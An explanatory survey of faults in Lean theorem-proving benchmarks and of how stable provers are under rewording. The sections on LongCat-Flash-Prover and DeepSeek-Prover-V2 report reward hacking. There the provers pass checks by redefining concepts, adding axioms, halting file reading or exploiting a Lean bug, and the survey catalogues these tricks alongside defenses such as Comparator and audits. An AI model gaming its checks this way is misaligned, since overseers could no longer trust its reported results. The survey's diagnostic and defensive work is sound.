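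A problem in FormalMath shows the effect. It asks for a proof that M is a proper subset of N, where M is the set of numbers a² + 1, N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, and a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, the set N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, which contains every element of M = {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. The formal version uses natural numbers, so when b is 1, 2, 3 or 4, Lean computes b² − 4b as 0 and the formula gives 5. N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which makes it a proper subset of M instead.

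Lean can also default to the wrong type. One problem asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. The formal version specified no type, so Lean used natural numbers, where division discards the remainder. Then 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, so the answer becomes 9.

### How corrections move scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified faults, corrected them by hand and tested two provers on both versions. All 20 original statements were unprovable, so both provers scored zero on them. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, so the faults had been lowering both provers' scores.

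Corrections can also lower scores. In ProofNet#, a revised version of ProofNet, people repaired statements that had been too weak. The tested provers had lower pass rates on the repaired statements.

Errors in opposite directions may cancel in the total. Suppose that a share u of a benchmark is impossible to prove and a share v is trivial because of a fault. If a prover solves a share p of the sound problems, its score is

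(1 − u − v) · p + v.

With u and v both at 5%, a prover that solves half of the sound problems scores 50%, the same as it would without the faults. One that solves 10% scores 14%, and one that solves 90% scores 86%, so the faults make weak and strong provers look more alike than they are.

A faulty statement that is impossible to prove wastes computing power during training, but it produces no accepted proofs to learn from. AlphaProof can even learn from disproving it. A faulty statement that is trivial to prove can be more harmful because its proofs earn full reward. If many training statements have contradictory assumptions, the policy may learn to look for a contradiction before it tries the intended mathematics.

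### The LongCat-Flash-Prover episode

Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, LongCat-Flash-Prover's pass rate on training problems jumped. The LongCat team found that the model was cheating. It could do so because the checks were weak and accepted proofs they should have rejected.

The checking program required only that the model's file compile and that it contain the target theorem unchanged. The model could edit everything else in the file, because a long proof often needs helper lemmas, extra definitions and additional parts of Mathlib. But a theorem's meaning depends on the definitions around it, so a model could change what the theorem meant without changing its text.

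The team later sorted the cheats it found into nine kinds. Some changed the problem by replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, redefining a concept it used, altering a value defined earlier in the file, or changing how Lean interprets a symbol. Others added an unproved assumption, either openly as an axiom or as a condition attached to everything in the file. The rest interfered with the checking, for example by making Lean stop reading the file before it reached the theorem, or by switching off the safeguard against circular arguments.

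Reinforcement learning is good at finding such tricks. Let s be the probability that an attempt yields a valid proof, and h the probability that it yields an invalid one that the checker accepts. Training raises s + h, since the reward is the same for both. Suppose h is 0.01. On an easy theorem with s = 0.5, cheats make up 2% of accepted attempts. On a hard theorem with s = 0.001, they make up 91%. GRPO also gives the largest advantages to rare successes, so a cheat that works once on a hard theorem is strongly reinforced. And a trick that ignores the theorem may work on nearly all theorems, while a proof usually helps with only a few similar ones. This would explain why the pass rate rose so abruptly.

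To fix the reward, the team wrote a parser, a program that turns Lean code into a tree showing its structure. The parser compares the original problem with the submitted file and rejects the file if it finds a forbidden change. The team then restarted training from step 80 with this check. To compare the results, the team generated proofs for 1,024 training cases with both the model that had exploited the old reward, at step 100, and the repaired model, at step 96, then applied the checks one after another.

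| Proofs that pass | Cheating model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem is also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Parser also finds no cheating | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The cheating model looked almost perfect under the old checks, but the parser rejected 71% of the proofs that had passed them. The repaired model produced far more valid proofs. The comparison does not include the model at step 80, so it is unclear whether the cheating model had lost some of its skill or had merely stopped using it.

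Of the repaired model's proofs, 702 had passed the earlier checks, but the parser still rejected 203 of them (29%). Some of these may have been legitimate proofs that broke a strict rule, but the model had probably learned some ways to exploit the checks before step 80.

### Proofs that Lean never checked

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 benefited from a bug in Lean itself. One of Lean's tactics searches the library for lemmas that might help with the current goal. It is meant for people still working on a proof, and it leaves a gap like the one marked by `sorry`. Lean normally warns about such gaps, but in older versions the tactic combined with a certain kind of type error could suppress the warning. Lean then reported no problem, although the kernel had never checked a complete proof. Lean 4.20.0 fixed the bug.

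Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three published DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs that relied on the bug, one on MiniF2F and two on PutnamBench. *LeanTree* (2025), a paper on software for proof search, had identified the two PutnamBench proofs as incorrect. It also suggests that the model with 7 billion parameters may have learned to use the bug while the one with 671 billion had not, which would explain why the smaller model did better on some problems about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. DeepSeek's paper had discussed the smaller model's results in a section on skill discovery.

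A year later, Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much the bug could affect a benchmark. They ran the 7-billion-parameter model on 659 PutnamBench problems using Lean 4.15.0, which still had the bug. They tested the model writing whole proofs and also tested a tree search that explored plans in ordinary language, favoring those that led to proofs Lean accepted. They then had Lean list the axioms behind every accepted proof and removed any proof that depended on the axiom for an unfilled gap.

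| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

These proofs had already passed the usual scan for the word `sorry`, which checks only the text of a proof. The audit removed between 31% and 44% of each total. Increasing the number of attempts from 32 to 128 whole proofs had seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of the five remained after the audit.

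The search found more of the false proofs than plain sampling did, as might be expected, since a false success raises the score of the plan that produced it and directs further attempts toward it. But Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search, and each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run. They found no such proofs from the Goedel or Kimina provers they tested, or from DeepSeek's model on the other three benchmarks. The fault therefore casts doubt mainly on the DeepSeek model's PutnamBench results.

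### Defenses and their limits

The Lean manual advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. Training on reward can produce the same tricks a deliberate attacker would use, even without any intent to harm. The table lists the main defenses.

| Defense | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An up-to-date version of Lean | Known bugs | Bugs that nobody has reported |
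| A list of the axioms used | Gaps and added assumptions | Altered definitions, tampering with Lean |
| Rechecking stored proofs with the kernel | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Altered definitions, corrupted proof files |
| Comparator | Altered statements, extra axioms, proofs the kernel rejects | A wrong original statement, faults in the kernel or in comparator itself |
| Review of the statement | A mismatch with the intended problem | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |

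A legitimate proof normally depends on at most three standard axioms, so any other axiom is a warning sign. One common extra axiom indicates that the proof relies on results computed by compiled code, which is fast but makes the proof only as reliable as Lean's compiler. Rute (2025) also argues that a strict checker should not depend on Lean's usual command for printing axioms, because that command is part of the user interface and may have bugs.

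Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, goes further by separating the problem from the proof. According to its documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, a trusted person writes the theorem in one file, and the prover submits another. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, which limits what its code can do to the rest of the computer. It then exports the result and checks that the theorem and every definition it relies on match the trusted file. Finally, it confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs it through the kernel again. The benchmark in Reservoir's *Lean Eval* counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the proof.

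This should stop the kinds of cheating seen in LongCat-Flash-Prover, since a redefined concept would no longer match the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that comparator does not address the bug behind the DeepSeek proofs. That seems to conflict with the documentation, which says that the kernel must accept the proof and that an unfilled gap counts as a forbidden axiom unless someone permits it.

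Comparator offers less protection when the prover must supply an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the task is to decide whether a conjecture is true. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a prover could define its answer as the conjecture itself and then prove the two are equivalent. This would pass every formal check, so someone still has to inspect the answer.

Comparator also depends on the kernel, which had several serious bugs in the summer of 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not affect comparator. A second bug did affect comparator, and skybrian quotes the developers' account of it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the forum Tildes. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole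 numbers. The proof had no gaps but exploited a fault in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug three days later, and the developers issued a fix within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists another bug that affected comparator.

A second, independently written kernel reduces this risk, and comparator can use one called nanoda. Nanoda did not share the Collatz bug, but according to Lean's release notes, it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Faults also occur outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. These cases are a good reason to update Lean promptly, but the cheating in LongCat-Flash-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did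 not require a flaw in the kernel.

None of these tools can check whether the original statement is right. Authors can take some easy precautions, such as turning off a setting that treats a mistyped name as a new variable. They can also publish unproved problems in a form that Lean doesn't add to its list of known facts, so that a prover can't cite a problem as its own solution.

Language models can help with the rest of the review, but mostly as a first filter. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested them on 92 problems, many with known errors. The two main models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, caught 87% and 91% of the errors, but only 30% and 24% of their warnings were correct. False alarms would probably be more common in a collection with fewer errors.

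Provers can expose faulty statements too. The formal version of one problem from the Erdős collection was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly short solution to a hard problem is therefore a good reason to reread the formal statement.

### Mistaking faults for ability or instability

A faulty check can make a prover look more capable than it is. Anyone watching only the pass rate would have mistaken the jump in LongCat-Flash-Prover's training for a breakthrough. The false proofs in the DeepSeek case are harder to spot because they were few and the model also produced many valid ones. They were concentrated on difficult problems, where a few extra solutions can change a ranking.

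Faulty statements can make a stable prover look unstable. To test stability, researchers rewrite a theorem and compare success rates on the two versions. The equations a + b = c and a = c − b are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic but not in Lean's natural numbers, where 2 − 3 equals 0. If a is 0, b is 3 and c is 2, the second equation holds and the first fails. Suppose a prover solves 60% of true theorems regardless of wording, and careless rewriting makes 10% of the new versions false. Its score will fall from 60% to 54% only because the false versions have no proof. Automatic translation from a paraphrased problem can introduce the same error.

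Cheating can distort such a test in either direction. A trick that ignores the theorem works equally well on every version, so the cheating LongCat model might have appeared almost perfectly stable. The DeepSeek exploit depended on particular expressions in the proof. The same pattern appeared in Vamshi and Yang's runs on other benchmarks but never produced an accepted false proof, although one of DeepSeek's published MiniF2F proofs had relied on the bug. Rewriting a theorem could therefore disable the exploit and lower the measured success rate, even if the prover was equally good at proving both versions.

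Researchers can guard against these errors by having Lean check that each version of a theorem implies the other, and by running comparator on every accepted proof. They also need to read the original statement, because two equivalent versions can both be wrong.

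## Do formal provers solve the same theorem when it is stated differently?

When researchers replaced the statements in a standard benchmark with equivalent ones, the scores of three open provers fell by two to seven percentage points. Results on a single theorem can change far more, from no successes in 64 attempts to success on every attempt. These figures come from small open models, and nobody seems to have published such a test of the systems that proved open problems in 2026.

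### Success invariance

A prover has success invariance if its success rate s is the same on equivalent statements:

s(T) = s(T′) whenever T and T′ are equivalent.

In May 2026, Olejniczak and colleagues proposed counting two statements, T and T′, as equivalent if one sequence of tactics turns the proof state of T into that of T′ and another sequence turns it back.

Reversibility matters because many tactics discard information. Suppose a theorem assumes x > 1, and a tactic replaces this assumption with x > 0. The step is sound because x > 1 implies x > 0, so any proof from the weaker assumption also proves the original theorem. But no tactic can recover x > 1 from x > 0, and the new theorem may be harder to prove, or even false. For real numbers, x > 1 implies x² > x, but x > 0 does not, as x = 1/2 shows. Equal success rates on those two statements would therefore be undesirable.

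Work on symmetry in machine learning usually deals with reversible changes, such as rotating an image, and describes them with group theory. Because tactics are often irreversible, Olejniczak and colleagues use a category instead. Its objects are statements, and its arrows are sequences of tactics that turn one statement into another, whether or not any sequence leads back. An experiment can try only some of these arrows, so a prover that looks stable may still be unstable under rewrites the experiment left out.

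Equivalent statements may need different proofs, even when the difference looks trivial:

```
theorem T₁ (n m : Nat) (h : m = n + 1) : n + 1 = m := h.symm

theorem T₂ (n m : Nat) (h : m = n + 1) : 1 + n = m := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm]
  exact h.symm
```

The term `h.symm` is the equation `h` with its two sides exchanged, and Lean accepts it as a complete proof of T₁. Lean rejects the same text as a proof of T₂ because it does not automatically treat 1 + n and n + 1 as the same expression. The proof of T₂ has to swap the 1 and the n first.

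### Proof equivariance

Proof equivariance concerns the proofs a prover writes as well as how often it succeeds. If a tactic t turns T into T′, it requires that

p(rest | T′) = p(t, rest | T) / p(t | T).

The right-hand side is the probability of each continuation among the attempts at T that begin with t. In the example, the tactic `rw [Nat.add_comm]` turns T₂ into T₁. When a prover opens an attempt at T₂ with this tactic, the rest of the attempt should therefore have the same distribution as its attempts at T₁.

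A prover that repeatedly samples a tactic from the current proof state and applies it has this property automatically. The probability of a whole proof is the product of the probabilities of its tactics, each of which depends only on the state where the tactic is applied. After the rewrite, the state is exactly the one from which T₁ starts, so the remaining tactics have the same probabilities as they would in a proof of T₁. A whole-proof prover isn't guaranteed to have this property, because each token it writes depends on the original text of the theorem.

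Adding a search with a limited budget breaks the match. A search on T₁ starts at the goal n + 1 = m and spends its entire budget on that goal and its subgoals. A search on T₂ may reach the same goal, but it also spends its budget on other goals and may never return to this one.

Even perfect equivariance does not make a prover stable. Suppose a prover solves T₁ 80% of the time. On T₂ it opens with the rewrite in 10% of attempts and then succeeds 80% of the time, and its other openings succeed 2% of the time. Its success rate on T₂ is

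0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098,

about an eighth of its rate on T₁. Equivariance does ensure that learning carries over. If training raises the success rate on T₁, it also raises the success rate of those attempts at T₂ that begin with the rewrite.

Provers that read only the proof state are unaffected by changes in notation that leave that state the same. For example, an author can write π in Lean as `π` or as `Real.pi`, and the proof state is the same either way, so such a prover has the same chance of proving both versions, even if it uses search. A whole-proof prover receives two different texts. These are mathematical results about idealized provers. Olejniczak and colleagues ran their experiments only on whole-proof provers, so it remains unclear how stable a system like AlphaProof is in practice.

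### How pass@k can hide instability

The pass@k formula gives these scores for a prover with success rates of 0.50 and 0.05 on two equivalent versions of a theorem:

| Attempts | s = 0.50 | s = 0.05 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| 8 | 99.6% | 34% | 66 points |
| 64 | about 100% | 96% | 4 points |

The tenfold difference in success rate almost disappears at 64 attempts. Averaging over a benchmark makes differences even harder to see, because problems that become easier after rewriting cancel out those that become harder.

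### Building a benchmark of equivalent statements

To measure success invariance, Olejniczak and colleagues built miniF2F-rw from the 488 problems of MiniF2F. The language model GPT-5.4 wrote 5 to 15 new versions of each problem. For a fifth of these, it also renamed the variables and assumptions. One original problem is to prove that exactly two positive whole numbers x satisfy x² + 4x + 4 < 20. One new version uses (x + 2)² < 20 and puts the 2 on the other side of the equation that gives the number of solutions.

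The researchers then read the rewrites and removed those that made a problem needlessly complicated, such as one that wrote 1 as the factorial of 0, or that did part of the proof by simplifying an expression. They required a Lean certificate that each remaining rewrite and its original imply each other. The certificate proves each assumption of one version from the assumptions of the other, then derives one conclusion from the other. Standard tactics proved many of these steps. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 attempted the others up to eight times each, and the researchers repaired some of the remaining failures by hand. About 5,700 of more than 7,500 statements remained.

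This procedure may make provers look a little more stable than they are. A rewrite was more likely to be kept if its link to the original was easy to prove, and one of the tested provers had supplied some of those proofs.

Two statements can also imply each other without being the same theorem. Mathlib contains proofs that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational, so each of these facts implies the other in Lean, since a proof of either implication can ignore its assumption. In *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026), a language model that was asked to prove pairs of statements equivalent did so, under two of the four prompts tried, for about two in five of the pairs that were not the same theorem. BEq+, an existing checker that restricts how the proof may proceed, accepted 54 of 100 non-equivalent pairs that the team had assembled as a test.

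Li and colleagues propose a stricter standard. Two statements count as equivalent only if a chain of allowed steps turns the first into the second and another chain turns the second into the first. The allowed steps are rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, changing variables, and weakening a statement, for example by dropping part of its conclusion. Their search program accepted none of the 100 false pairs, but it recognized only 65.6% of the equivalent pairs in a larger test set.

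The certificates in miniF2F-rw fall between these two standards. Matching assumptions with assumptions and conclusion with conclusion rules out many irrelevant proofs. But some problems have no assumptions, so a tactic may prove the old conclusion without using the new one. For these problems, the main evidence that the rewrite states the same problem is the researchers' own reading.

### Results on miniF2F-rw

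The team first tested three open provers that write a proof without reasoning at length beforehand. Each prover made 64 attempts at every statement. In the table, "rewritten" means the prover made all 64 attempts on one randomly chosen rewrite of each problem. The scores for rewrites are averages over 20,000 random selections, with standard deviations of about one point.

| Prover and attempts | Validation, original | Validation, rewritten | Test, original | Test, rewritten |
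|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 8 | 78.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 64 | 79.5% | 75.3% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT, 8 | 57.7% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT, 64 | 64.8% | 60.9% | 57.8% | 55.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO, 8 | 58.6% | 53.9% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO, 64 | 64.3% | 61.6% | 59.0% | 56.4% |

Every prover did worse on the rewrites than on the originals in every comparison. If the original wording gave provers no advantage, rewriting would help about as often as it hurts. The way people originally wrote these problems, or something associated with it, therefore seems to help provers.

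Rewriting the problems lowered DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score at eight attempts by 7.3 points on the validation half but only 2.0 on the test half. Its training probably explains much of this difference. According to *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), its developers used the validation problems in training and reserved the test problems for evaluation. Training found proofs for 90.2% of the validation problems, so the model had practiced on their original wording and lost that advantage when they were rewritten.

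The effect of extra attempts fits this explanation. Going from 8 attempts to 64 added only 1.1 points on the original validation problems but 4.2 on their rewrites. On the test half, it added 5.1 points on both the originals and the rewrites. A model that has learned a proof of a particular statement will usually produce it within a few attempts, so further attempts help little unless the statement is rewritten.

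The drop on the test half thus better predicts how this model would handle a new theorem, and at 2.0 points it is only about twice the standard deviation. The Goedel provers also lost more on the validation half than on the test half: 6.1 points against 4.3 for one, and 4.7 against 3.4 for the other. Ordinary differences between the two sets of problems may therefore explain part of the gap between the halves.

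A smaller test covered three provers that reason at length before writing a proof: Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B in its reasoning mode. The provers lost 2.8 to 4.7 points with one attempt per problem. With 32 attempts, they lost 0.6 to 2.0 points, partly because pass@k hides differences.

Olejniczak and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning makes provers more robust. Only DeepSeek's model ran both with and without reasoning, so it allows the only direct comparison. With eight attempts, reasoning reduced its loss on the validation half from 7.3 points to 2.2. On the test half, the loss was 2.0 points without reasoning and 2.5 with it. Reasoning may therefore make the model less dependent on wording it has practiced with, but there is no sign here that it helps on unfamiliar problems.

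### From 0 of 64 to 16 of 16

Results on a single theorem can change enormously even with averages of this size. In several of the team's examples, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at the original statement but solved a rewritten version in 8 of 16 attempts, or in all 16.

Chance cannot explain a jump from 0 of 64 to 16 of 16. If the true success rate on the original were above 4.6%, 64 straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time. If the true rate on the rewrite were below 83%, 16 straight successes would be just as unlikely, so the two rates must differ by a factor of roughly 18 or more. The researchers picked these examples because they were striking, so they show how large the effect can be but not how common it is.

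In these cases the rewrite was easier to prove. A proof of the rewrite also yields a proof of the original, so a user can benefit from trying several versions of a theorem, and the same team built a method on this idea. The examples also show that 64 failed attempts are weaker evidence than they seem that a theorem is beyond a prover, since here the prover could solve the theorem reliably once someone rephrased it.

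### Ineq-Comp and slightly larger changes

The drops were much bigger on an earlier benchmark, *Ineq-Comp* (Zhao, Geng and colleagues, 2025), but its variants are new problems closely related to the originals. People with olympiad experience wrote 75 inequalities with Lean proofs. Most of the inequalities follow from a standard result, such as the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM). The researchers then made two variants of each.

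The first, Type I, combines two copies of the inequality in different variables. For positive numbers, x² + y² ≥ 2xy becomes

(x² + y²)(z² + w²) ≥ 4xyzw.

A person who can prove the original inequality can prove each half and multiply the results. The second type of variation, Type II, replaces each variable with an expression. For example, replacing x and y with their squares in x² + y² ≥ 2xy gives x⁴ + y⁴ ≥ 2x²y², which follows immediately from the original.

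The table shows the results for the 25 AM-GM problems.

| Prover | Originals, 32 attempts | Type II, 32 attempts | Type I, 32 attempts | Type I, 3,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.0% | 52.5% | 58.6% | 84% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 59.4% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 44% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 48.6% | 14.0% | 0.4% | 4% |

Some decline on Type I problems is reasonable, because the prover has to get two arguments right in the same attempt. If the two were independent, a success rate of s on the original would become s² on the variant. An original that a prover solves within 32 attempts usually has an s of at least 0.03. At that rate, s² is about 0.0009, which gives a 94% chance of at least one success in 3,200 attempts. Under this assumption, a prover should solve about as many Type I variants in 3,200 attempts as originals in 32.

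DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passes this test, with 84% against 75%, so its lower Type I score at 32 attempts could be due to the extra work alone. Goedel-Prover-SFT fails it, with 4% against 48.6%. It can prove the inequality but almost never splits the combined problem into two copies of it. On problems based on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, though, the same prover scored 32% against 34.8%, so the weakness depends on the kind of problem. Zhao and colleagues found that most provers apply an automatic tactic that looks for sums of squares to the entire inequality, which probably works less well when the number of variables doubles.

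The drop also occurred in InternLM2.5-StepProver, a tree-search prover that works one tactic at a time. With its largest budget, it solved 44% of the original AM-GM problems and none of the Type I variants. This does not contradict the theory of proof equivariance, which only covers statements that a tactic can turn into each other.

The researchers also gave some models a complete proof of the original inequality along with the variant. They conclude that performance remained poor, but their figures show a large improvement. With 128 attempts and no preliminary reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged about 20% across the six groups of variants without the proof and 52% with it. The remaining failures are surprising, since the model already had the main part of the argument. It solved only 16% of Type I AM-GM problems.

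### MathAdv and thirty expert rewrites

In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) collected 321 problems from 13 areas of undergraduate and graduate mathematics. For 30 of them, experts wrote a version that looks substantially different but needs the same mathematical ideas. For example, one original problem is to prove that all weighted averages of three given points form a certain triangle, and the rewritten version is to prove that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points.

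These changes are more substantial than those in miniF2F-rw. Mathematicians would regard the two statements in the triangle example as the same fact, but proving the second also requires knowing, or proving, that the smallest convex set containing some points consists of their weighted averages. A prover could therefore fail on such a rewrite because of a gap in its knowledge of Mathlib.

The researchers counted the pairs in which a prover solved only one version. Goedel-Prover-V2, the most successful prover in their main test, had six such pairs, and in all six it solved the original but failed the rewrite. They conclude that current provers' success depends on how a problem is presented, and that this pattern appears across model families.

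Counts this small could be due to chance. If the choice of version made no difference, each pair with different outcomes would be equally likely to favor either version. A 6–0 split in either direction would then have probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or about 0.03, and a split of 4–2 or more extreme would have probability 44/64, or about 0.69. The table applies this test to every prover that had at least one such pair.

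| Only original solved – only rewrite solved | Provers | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 0.03 |
| 4–0 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.13 |
| 4–2 | Six provers | 0.69 |
| 3–1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.63 |
| 3–2 | InternLM2.5-StepProver | 1.00 |
| 2–1 | GPT-5.4 | 1.00 |
| 2–2 | Two provers | 1.00 |

Only the result for Goedel-Prover-V2 stands out, and it is weaker evidence because it is the most extreme of many results. Seven provers each had six pairs with different outcomes. If their results were independent, the probability that at least one would show a 6–0 split by chance is about 20%.

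Eleven of the 14 systems did better on the originals, and none did better on the rewrites. This agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the systems were tested on the same 30 pairs and several are versions of the same model. If a handful of the rewrites are harder than their originals, every prover will tend to do better on the originals. The results on miniF2F-rw, which is much larger and has formal certificates, point in the same direction, but the MathAdv counts alone do not establish that provers are sensitive to presentation.

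### Hints that make a prover worse

Yuan and colleagues also tested changing the text around a theorem while keeping the theorem the same. For most problems, they had written a multiple-choice question about which theorem or method is most useful. They turned the question and its correct answer into a hint and added that hint to the prompt.

The hints helped two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, write correct Lean proofs more often, but substantially hurt the performance of two specialized provers, Goedel-Prover-SFT and Goedel-Prover-DPO. A relevant and correct hint can't make a theorem harder, so the drop is a clear case of instability under a change of context.

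The specialized provers may have been unable to use the hints. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they scored 21.2% and 19.5%. The published example has five options, so guessing would give about 20%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 75% and DeepSeek-R1 about 52%. For the Goedel provers, a hint may be little more than unfamiliar text between the instructions and the theorem. The experiment did not include an irrelevant hint of the same length, which would help separate the effect of the advice from the effect of an unusual prompt.

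### Translation from ordinary language

A theorem in ordinary language needs a Lean translation before a prover can begin, so the wording can also matter at the translation step. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) rephrased problems with fixed rules, such as changing "if … then" to "whenever", and left all formulas unchanged. They tested GPT-5.4, three older OpenAI models and three open models with 7 billion parameters. The OpenAI models always gave the same output when sent the same text twice, so any change in their output came from the rewording.

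Rewording hardly changed how often the OpenAI models' translations compiled, but it changed which ones did. On undergraduate problems, 12.3% of o4-mini's translations compiled before rewording and 12.0% after, but both versions compiled in only 6.8% of cases. Almost half of the translations that had compiled no longer did, and a similar number of others started to. GPT-5.4 was steadier, with about 92% of its working translations on MiniF2F still compiling after rewording. When both versions compiled, they were usually almost identical, so the errors that rewording caused mostly stopped the code from compiling and seldom changed its meaning. A typical error was to write `SimpleGroup` for a definition that Mathlib calls `IsSimpleGroup`.

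Feng and colleagues' main result, that the two translations agree in 19% to 56% of cases, is hard to reconcile with these compilation rates. By their definition, translations can agree only if both compile. For the OpenAI models, both compiled in at most 21% of cases, so it is safer to rely on the compilation rates.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) studied the translation of whole proofs into Lean 4. In June 2026 they tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, four specialized provers and two systems built for this task, ProofBridge and ProofFlow. They paraphrased each theorem and its proof in four ways. They counted a translation as correct if it compiled and a language model judged it faithful to the text.

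On MiniF2F, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 17.2% and 22.5% depending on the style of the problem statement. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B rose from 1.2% on the original text to 12.7% on one paraphrase. ProofBridge beat Gemini by 4.1 points on the original text but lost to it on all four paraphrases. These scores come from one output per problem, so some of the variation is luck. When the researchers drew eight outputs per problem, they still found a small but consistent effect of style.

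They also made small edits that changed the meaning. If a proof said that 2x + 3 = 17 gives 2x = 14, they might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation would reproduce the false step so that Lean could detect it. The four provers and Gemini almost always restored the original instead. Among Gemini's outputs on edited MiniF2F proofs that contained either the original or the edited number, 95.9% contained the original. ProofBridge and ProofFlow followed the edits more often but still restored the original in more than half of such cases. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which favors correcting mistakes.

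That excuse is weaker for edits to the theorem itself. On MiniF2F, ProofBridge's output reflected almost 80% of these edits. Gemini's reflected fewer than a quarter, and it usually wrote the original theorem instead of the edited one. A model that reproduces a memorized version of a famous problem would pass any stability test based only on paraphrases, so a good test also needs edits that should change the output.

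### Frontier systems

The strongest general-purpose models in these experiments are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4's only result on rewritten theorems is the 2–1 split in MathAdv, which is almost no evidence, and Gemini translated proofs but did not have to find any. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are much older. The MathAdv team also ran GPT-5.4 as an agent that could search Mathlib and check its work in Lean. The agent solved 21 problems the plain model missed, but the team did not include it in their comparison of originals and rewrites. None of the studies tested AlphaProof, Aristotle, Seed-Prover 1.5, or the agents that solved nearly all of PutnamBench.

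Results for small provers may not carry over to such agents. A model that writes a proof in one pass must prove the statement as given, whereas an agent can restate the theorem in a more convenient form, prove that version and use Lean to check the conversion. This should reduce the effect of wording on whether the agent eventually succeeds, so a test would also need to compare how much compute the proofs take.

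Such a test would be affordable. At Eureka's average cost of $0.17 per problem, 16 runs on each of eight versions of all 672 PutnamBench problems would cost about $15,000.

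## Do natural-language solvers hold up when a problem or its context changes?

Models that solve problems in ordinary language now cope well with several changes that should not matter. Adding irrelevant sentences to school problems barely affects a leading 2026 model, and GPT-5.4 solves contest problems almost as well when the text is scrambled. But models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed when a small edit ruled out the familiar method, and leading models from late 2025 often tried to prove false theorems. It is less clear how much newer models have improved in these two areas.

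The right response depends on the change, and a drop in accuracy can have causes other than instability.

| Change | What should happen | What else could cause a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, renaming, irrelevant text | Same answer | The new text is ambiguous |
| New numbers | New answer, same method | Harder arithmetic |
| A changed condition | New answer, perhaps a new method | A harder problem |
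| A false or contradictory premise | The model points it out | The falsehood is hard to detect |

Most of these tests check only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a success. The two main exceptions are a large set of altered Putnam problems and BrokenMath, a collection of false theorems. In both, language models judge the written proofs.

### How many attempts a test needs

A model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, even when the wording is identical. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on the same 87 Putnam problems. It scored 43.7%, 43.7% and 40.2%.

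Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time and a reworded version 75% of the time. With n attempts at each version, the standard error of the measured difference is

√((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25) / n) = √(0.3475 / n).

With 16 attempts, that is about 15 percentage points, three times the real drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error has to be about 2.8 times smaller than the drop. This requires

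n = 0.3475 × (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,090

attempts at each version.

A benchmark can spread its attempts over many problems, but the effect of rewording also varies from problem to problem. With N problems and k attempts at each version, the standard error of the average drop is

√((τ² + 2w/k) / N).

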